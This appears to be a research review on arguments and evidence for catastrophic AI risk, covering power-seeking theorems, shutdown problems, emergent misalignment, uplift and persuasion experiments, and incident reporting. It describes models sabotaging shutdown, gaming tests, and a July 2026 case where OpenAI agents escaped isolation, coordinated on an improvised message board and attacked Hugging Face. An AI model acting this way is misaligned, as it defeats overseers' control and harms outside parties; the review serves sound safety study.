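The off-switch game also assumes that the robot's final aim is the person's benefit. If developers can't reliably give a system the goal they intend, they may fail to give it this one too. The game therefore supports the claim that a system with the right aim and suitable uncertainty would accept correction from a competent person, but it doesn't show how to train such a system.

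Other theorists have tried to make an agent safe to switch off even if its goal is wrong. One attempt, by Nate Soares and others in 2015, at best made an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. *The shutdown problem* (2024) sets a stricter target. The agent must shut down when someone presses a button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Three theorems in the paper indicate that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so. A safe design may still be possible, but designers would have to give up at least one of those conditions.

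### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Critics of the informal argument have long suspected that it projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to test this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by asking which actions would be best for an agent with an arbitrary goal, without assuming any human-like drive.

Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time.

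Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents. *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect from state *s* onwards, with later rewards counting for less. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over possible goals, and the factor in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents.

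Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off has only one future, with an average reward of 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so this agent's power is 2/3.

The main theorems are about how many goals favour each choice. For example, a patient agent might have to end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. Its goal gives these states the values 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being switched off comes first in two of the six possible orders and a room comes first in the other four, so two thirds of the goals favour staying on. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%.

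Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Reassigning the rewards of any reward function to different states, in every possible way, produces a set of goals. If one choice leaves open at least the same range of futures as another, at least as many of these goals favour it as favour the alternative. The condition is strict, because the larger set of futures must contain an exact copy of the smaller one after a relabelling of states. A separate theorem covers more environments, for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. In a world with Pac-Man's rules but an arbitrary score function, most goals favour staying alive.

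"Power-seeking" in the theorems includes some behaviour that doesn't sound sinister. The results suggest that an agent in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it removes options. They also imply that a patient robot will tend not to idle for ever in any one spot, because there are so many others.

Turner and colleagues note that their theorems apply to optimal policies, while in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They also note that agents in real tasks can observe only part of the world, which their model doesn't allow for. They still expect the main conclusions to hold in practice, partly because researchers aim to bring learned behaviour closer to the optimum. Later theorems, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli in 2022 and by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in 2023, extend the approach to a wider class of decision-makers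 and to trained agents. Tarsney objects that such theorems still depend on fairly specific assumptions, such as that the agent is maximising a running total of rewards or that training has prepared it to do so.

A tendency to avoid shutdown also does not imply a tendency to harm people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they do not prove it, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. Thorstad argues that the theorems support a later step in the argument than the one in dispute. Resistance to shutdown would matter a great deal if a system were already trying to disempower humanity, but it does not show that the system would try.

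### From usefulness to pursuit

Gallow finds it plausible that some of the things on Bostrom's list would help with most goals, but he denies that a system will therefore pursue them. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, yet he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take time he values more and would probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligence that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would defeat its purpose by first stockpiling resources.

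One reply is that gaining power would have only minor downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires, which we shouldn't guess at under the orthogonality thesis. This seems only partly right. How much an agent minds failing depends on its desires, but a more capable system would also fail less often. The milk example is also unusually simple. Many tasks that companies want AI agents to do take much longer, and for some of these, gathering resources first could be worth the delay.

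Thorstad puts more emphasis on how far a system would go to gain power. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For the informal argument to succeed, a system must want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its rivals, since it may care at least somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

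These comparisons rely on agents that already care somewhat about others. Human beings and governments usually do, but step 4 casts doubt on whether a trained AI system would. Thorstad thinks current language models give grounds for optimism, because they understand moral reasons and are therefore less likely to take a badly worded instruction literally. He told GPT-4o, by then an older model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and said its goal would be to save lives.

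The answer is evidence that a language model can recognise what is wrong with Russell's scenario, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do after long training on a reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that trainers may accidentally reward power-seeking because it often produces useful results. If they penalise it whenever they notice it, they may teach the system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is looking. This route to dangerous behaviour does not depend on the system having a random goal.

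Gallow also tested the convergence thesis formally. He assumed that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires and worked out which choices they would make rational. He found that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. In his view, the three biases give some reason to worry but at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

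Even the bias towards preserving desires is controversial. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not irrational, because it no longer has the goal it is failing to serve. But an agent that foresees the change while it still has the old goal can see that the change will make achieving that goal less likely, and it must decide then whether to allow it. The dispute matters for safety because developers who discover that a system has the wrong goal will want to retrain it.

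A separate difficulty is defining what it means to "promote" a goal. In everyday speech, a means promotes an end if it makes the end more likely. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* explains why Bostrom's argument needs a more precise definition, and considers whether the definitions philosophers have proposed can support his conclusion about the danger of AI.

Tarsney offers the most direct reply to the critics, responding to Gallow and to an earlier working paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He gives the agent a decision tree that ends in one of several outcomes and lets it value these outcomes in any way, instead of giving it a reward in every state. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, though knowing this may not help much in predicting what an agent will do.

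A path that lets an agent choose among outcomes A, B and C is at least as good, whatever the agent wants, as one that lets it choose only between A and B. But if one path leads to A or B and another to C or D, neither offers more power for every possible goal, and predicting the agent's choice requires knowing what it wants. Many real decisions are probably like this. Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favourite. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. If he is right, convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems that would be dangerous to test than of those that researchers can safely test today.

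### Counting goals and estimating probability

The power-seeking theorems concern the number of goals that favour seeking power, which gives a probability only if we assume how likely each goal is. In the example with two rooms, four of the six possible orders favour staying on, but the agent has a two-thirds chance of avoiding shutdown only if all six are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that we should expect power-seeking from an arbitrary reward function if we have no other information, but that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

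Counts also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move between its states, for example by counting sheep, but can never leave. If the agent can settle in any of eight Dreamland states or either of the two rooms, then by a count like the earlier one, 80% of goals favour going to Dreamland. Yet an agent in Dreamland is as harmless as one that is off.

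Thorstad concludes that the theory faces a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy fix. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states no longer predicts behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown also fails. This is a strong objection to reading the theorems as predictions. It is weaker against the coffee example, because a robot that is counting sheep can't fetch coffee, however many sheep-counting states there are.

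Thorstad also objects that reassigned goals may be far from any that could really have arisen. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to these two outcomes would make him prefer robbery, but that doesn't make his honesty a matter of luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do would greatly increase the number of bad rearrangements without making him any more likely to do harm. Similarly, a system that can learn values and is trained on reasonable data might be very unlikely to end up with most of the goals that the theorems count.

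The comparison assumes that training shapes an AI system's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's. Nobody has established this for very capable systems. Training could also err systematically, for instance by rewarding whatever looks good to the people who check the results. Tarsney says he is unsure how much weight to give the overall argument, partly because it is unclear whether aligning advanced agents will be hard.

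Both sides can make their case without showing what most goals would favour. If companies deploy a hundred systems with independent goals, and each has a 1% chance of seeking catastrophic power, the chance that at least one would seek it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real systems are often copies of the same model, so their goals would not be independent, and the other systems might help to stop a dangerous one. Conversely, even if most conceivable goals were dangerous, training could still almost always produce a safe one.

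To arrive at an overall probability, a forecaster also needs premises that no theorem about goals can supply. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote an influential report on power-seeking AI in 2021, divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build sufficiently powerful AI agents.
- There are strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
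- Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered.
- This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. If each of the six claims were 80% likely, the result would be about 26%, and if each were 60% likely, it would be about 5%. His own estimate was above 10%. The convergence arguments bear mainly on the third and fourth claims. To settle those two, researchers would need to know how often training produces each kind of goal.

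## Experiments on AI models and with people

Experiments can provide some of the numbers that theory can't, but only for one step at a time in a sequence of events that might end in catastrophe. It would be unethical to give amateurs a dangerous pathogen to see whether a chatbot helps them grow it, so researchers use a safe substitute. For instance, they ask people with almost no laboratory experience to produce a harmless virus that makes cells glow green.

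How much an experimental result matters depends on what else an attack requires. Suppose an attack needs a willing attacker, laboratory skill, the right materials and a way to spread the agent. If AI doubles the chance that the attacker masters the laboratory work, and the other chances stay the same, the chance of the whole attack doubles too, though it may still be small. A negative result could matter more, because an attack fails if any one of these requirements isn't met. But negative results are harder to establish and go out of date sooner.

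### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by training it further on a small set of examples of computer code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026.

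The experiment is relevant to the claim that developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend. The training examples contained no violence or opinions about humanity, yet the model's behaviour changed in both respects. A copy that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so the cause seems to be the flaws in the code rather than the extra training.

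How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing the results, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the better guide to the model's general behavior.

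Schreiber and Goldstein, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, found the effect again in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained separate copies of each model on insecure and secure code, doing each training twice from different random starting points, and had the trained models complete 240 unfinished sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a model trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. Only two of the 12 models showed a clear effect in both runs, and three others showed it in one. The two were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

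Domingues and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tried eight open models and 13 sets of training data and found no clear link with model size. Their most affected model had only 14 billion parameters. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because none of the eight models was larger than 70 billion parameters, and insecure code produced an average rate of misaligned answers of about zero on Betley's eight questions, as Schreiber and Goldstein would predict for models of that size. Other training data had a much stronger effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27% to 35% of the time. Insecure code therefore seems to have only a weak effect on smaller models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar finding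 from 2025 that, in two families of open models, insecure code caused such misalignment only in versions specialised for programming.

Schreiber and Goldstein regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping earlier would have prevented the misbehaviour and kept at least 90% of the skill being taught. This is useful to a company that is looking for the problem. But Schreiber and Goldstein found each stopping point by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained on secure code, and a company that doesn't know its data are flawed wouldn't have a comparison model like that.

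The measurements are unreliable. Most studies use a second language model to score the answers. In *Position*, a critique also from ETH Zurich, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-scored one set of answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they fine-tuned a small model on odd but harmless material, the rate was 5.9% for unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for toilet-related text. A rate of a few per cent is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison group.

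Three of the critics then joined Domingues to build a better test. It has 3,202 items, measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and compares nearly every fine-tuned model with a control trained on the same prompts but with good answers. The controls barely changed, so the effect still appears under the stricter method. Some of it may be a general loss of ability, since the most affected model also scored almost seven percentage points lower on tests of ordinary ability. All of these experiments record what models write when someone asks them a question, so they don't show whether a model that recommends wiping out humanity would try to do it.

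### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused to make a biological weapon. Most of them work at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one is at METR, which evaluates AI models, so this is not a university study. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but did not give them authority over it.

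The trial involved 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

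The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result does not prove that AI gave no help, because the whole trial had only nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

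Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, far higher than the rates they saw. They calculate that, at the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in the trial, which included accurate pipetting and measuring RNA, to get more out of the data. Using a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range and about an 86% chance that it is above 1, meaning that AI helps. The main analysis had the same upper limit by coincidence, but it measured success at completing the whole sequence rather than a single typical task. The researchers chose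 the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the step. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

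Someone trying to make a weapon would face obstacles that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. The participants may also have got less from the models than more practised users would. For example, 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice.

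The trial also can't show what the models of 2026 can do, because it ended in August 2025 and participants had GPT-5 only in its last weeks. One of the main problems in the DNA task was that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues say that newer tools built for biology make far fewer such errors. People are also getting better at using AI, and software that connects a model to laboratory equipment could remove some of the manual work. Each of these changes could raise the benefit above 1.4, but the size of the increase can't be calculated from the trial.

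### AI against human persuaders

AI persuasion could contribute to a catastrophe through fraud or propaganda on a scale that no human workforce could manage. An AI system with aims of its own might also win over the people responsible for checking it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers came from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics, and the institute funded the work.

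In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift by humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
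|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About eight hours of paid research and five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, and the best could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

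The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing when a partner's claims were false.

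In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a company that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments answered, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable. It isn't known whether the lasting effects of repeated conversations would add up.

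This is statistically the strongest of the four studies, because the samples are large and the researchers preregistered the main analyses, though not the follow-up. Its weakness is that the experiment differs greatly from a situation that could lead to catastrophe. The participants were paid to have a long conversation with a stranger and could lose at most a pound. An official deciding whether to trust an AI system has more at stake and more time to check, and can ask colleagues.

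### AI agents as researchers

Some forecasts of catastrophe assume an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and their capabilities grow faster and faster. This requires AI agents that can do AI research. Agents already beat human experts at some tasks measured by a fixed metric, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. It is less clear whether they can handle open-ended questions, where they must also decide what to test and when to give up on an idea.

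*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the work of a core team at Princeton, with co-authors who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, Toronto, Georgetown, Johns Hopkins and Stanford. The team gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the answers could not be in the training data or online. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

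Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help: they repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete manuscripts. Of the 11 co-authors who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

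Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a tiny sample, and that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the question in their own way. They also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They reran one of the projects with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software, and saw nearly all of the same failures. They published the reviews, and the logs for the one paper that has since become public, so that sceptics can judge for themselves.

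The experiment has no human comparison. The original authors spent months on their papers, and a good researcher with six days might have been rejected too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would not have helped, because the agents left resources unused and the graders objected to their choices, not to the amount of work. That is persuasive about these two runs, but the study doesn't show how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. If much of that progress comes from engineering and from raising scores on fixed metrics, agents like these could already speed it up considerably. The result is evidence against the idea that the models tested could replace AI researchers, but much weaker evidence about whether they make researchers faster.

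### Artificial settings and recognised tests

Critics often object that an experiment created the behaviour it reports. In one set of tests, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down despite instructions to allow it, which looked like self-preservation. According to Gupta and colleagues, later investigators traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish their task. If ambiguity was the cause, clearer instructions should solve the problem. The incentive to finish the task is more worrying, because it is also why Russell's coffee-fetching robot would resist being switched off.

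Tests of deception have a similar problem. If a researcher tells a model to play a dishonest character and then counts its lies, the model may only be following instructions. Gupta and colleagues checked one widely used set of deception scenarios and found that 18% lacked the true answer needed to tell whether the model had lied. Researchers who study oversight test whether people or software can catch an AI system misbehaving. They face comparable difficulties, because a detector may respond to dramatic subject matter instead of dishonesty.

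Gupta and colleagues want researchers to match their claims to the evidence, and do not dismiss such experiments as worthless. A record of what a model did supports a claim about its behaviour, but researchers need further experiments to rule out simpler explanations before making claims about its motives. Claims about behaviour are enough for many safety decisions, since a system that has disabled its off switch is a problem for its operator regardless of why it did so.

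More realistic experiments can also lower estimates of risk. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but the laboratory trial found that models helped novices much less than those scores might suggest, partly because the novices could not tell when a model was wrong.

A harder objection is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and that models also exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Tests can understate the risk if a model hides what it would do, or overstate it if the model plays along with an obviously staged drama. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that this was an evaluation. They thought concealment was becoming impractical with capable models, and openness let them explain exactly what a good result would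 be. This approach works for measuring what a model can do when it tries, but it would not show whether a model misbehaves when it believes nobody is watching.

The biology and persuasion studies are less exposed to this problem because they measured what people did, such as whether they kept a cell culture alive or gave money. These outcomes can be observed directly, whatever the model has inferred about its situation. A model could still give worse advice than it is capable of, but then the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

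### How quickly results age

Hong and colleagues published their trial about six months after it ended, and by the summer of 2026 Kirgis and colleagues were working with models several versions newer than those in the trial. Some delay is unavoidable because researchers need time to recruit people, run a trial for weeks and analyse the samples, while companies release new models every few months. Restricted access can add to the delay. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

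If a model could do something in 2025, a later one usually can too, so a positive result about capability remains useful as a minimum. This applies to the persuasion results, unless companies deliberately make their models less persuasive. Findings that a model failed go out of date much faster. The agents' rejected papers show the limits of two models in mid-2026, and the weak benefit in the biology laboratory was measured with models from a year earlier.

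Unlike capabilities, tendencies show no obvious trend. The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned were the least prone to emergent misalignment, and one of them hardly changed. This is weak evidence of progress, because the pattern did not hold across the other models. The model that hardly changed also has an unusual internal design, so the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on it.

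The best remedy is to design experiments that others can rerun. Domingues and colleagues have published their test as software that other researchers can extend with more models and training data. Kirgis and colleagues can use any unpublished paper whose authors are willing to grade the result, and they plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models.

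## Observation of deployed systems and the limits of outside access

University researchers learn what AI systems do in ordinary use mainly from incident reports, documents companies publish, and what anyone can observe in a released product. These sources reveal little about what happens inside the companies, where a serious incident began in July 2026.

### Incident reports

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from the public and specialists. A tracker attached to the AI Risk Repository, MIT's catalogue of AI risks, sorts these reports by type. It covered 1,600 incidents in November 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model classifies each incident from the reports, using the scheme in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification*. It records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm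 was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. It also rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that about half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

Reporting is voluntary, so the database contains only incidents that people notice, recognise as involving AI and choose to report. A fake video of a politician is public and fairly easy to identify, but a company hit by a cyberattack may not know whether the attacker used AI, and may prefer to keep quiet. This could help explain why an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* listed very few cyberattacks among incidents with malicious causes, although Bengio and colleagues count cybersecurity among the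 areas with robust evidence.

The number of incidents is also a poor guide to risk without a measure of how much people use AI. If use grew tenfold while reported incidents doubled, incidents per use would fall by 80%, even though a chart of incidents would show a steep rise. The share of incidents attributed to weak or unreliable systems fell between 2021 and 2025, but this doesn't prove that AI became more reliable, because a surge in fraud would shrink every other share even if the number of failures stayed the same.

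The MIT team has spot-checked the language model's classifications but has not completed a systematic validation, and it advises users to treat trends as indicative. The tracker is therefore better evidence that a kind of harm occurs than of how common it is.

### What companies publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Eight of its nine authors work at universities. The team used chatbots to find 95 candidates and kept those that could act with little supervision, were open to the public and had many users or an important developer. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second person checked every entry. They did not test how the agents behave.

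Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 (56%) of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. Across all 1,350 fields, they found none for 227, which means that 92 of the other 1,110 fields, or about 8%, were empty. Developers disclosed no results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found outside testing documented for only three.

Only four agents had safety documentation for the agent itself rather than for the underlying model. This matters because the same model can do much more damage when a developer connects it to a company's email and payment systems than when it can only answer questions.

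A company with an empty field may have done testing but not published the results. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The selection also favours large companies, and the researchers may have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. It excludes products that companies use only internally, so the research model behind most of the July 2026 incident would not have qualified.

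The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found plenty of information about what agents can do but little about their safety. The two editions used different selection rules, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

A second index rates companies instead of products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the general models on which other products are built. The researchers, from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, asked each company to report on topics such as its training data, computing, risk tests and how its models are used. Seven did, and the researchers gathered information on the other six themselves.

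The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Without IBM, the average would be about 36.

The fall from 58 is somewhat hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed both the questions and the list of companies. New companies can't account for all of it, since six companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost between 2 and 37 points. Some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

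The index is biased towards companies that cooperate. Those that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which may partly reflect the effort they put into answering the researchers. A company with a dangerous product can also score highly, because the index measures openness rather than safety.

### Watching released products

Outsiders can find problems that a company's documents do not mention. In 2025 security researchers showed that Comet, Perplexity's web browser with an AI agent, could treat text hidden on a web page as instructions. This work filled a gap, because Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no documented outside testing.

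Agents' activity across the internet is harder to study. Six of the 30 agents identify themselves to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Even with a website's complete traffic records, a researcher might therefore be unable to tell agents from people.

### The Hugging Face investigation

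In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents that were meant to work in isolation found ways to communicate and reach the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident with the help of outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published a separate account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for the nonprofit METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.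 They took no payment from OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. To check whether the transcripts were reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

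METR has listed what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The table compares METR's list with what Wijk and colleagues had.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the internal model behind the rest |
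| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts supplied by OpenAI, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI also asked the outsiders to look only at 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events took place, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The formal window began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from the week of 7 July. This left out the months in which agents had learned to pass messages during training, and the six days after 13 July, when they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

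Readers must therefore rely on OpenAI's own account for some of the most important questions. OpenAI says that an internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was. It also says that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. These admissions are credible because they embarrass the company, but outsiders can't tell what else the records contain.

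OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts they marked in the text. One of those cuts concerned how the internal model was trained and used.

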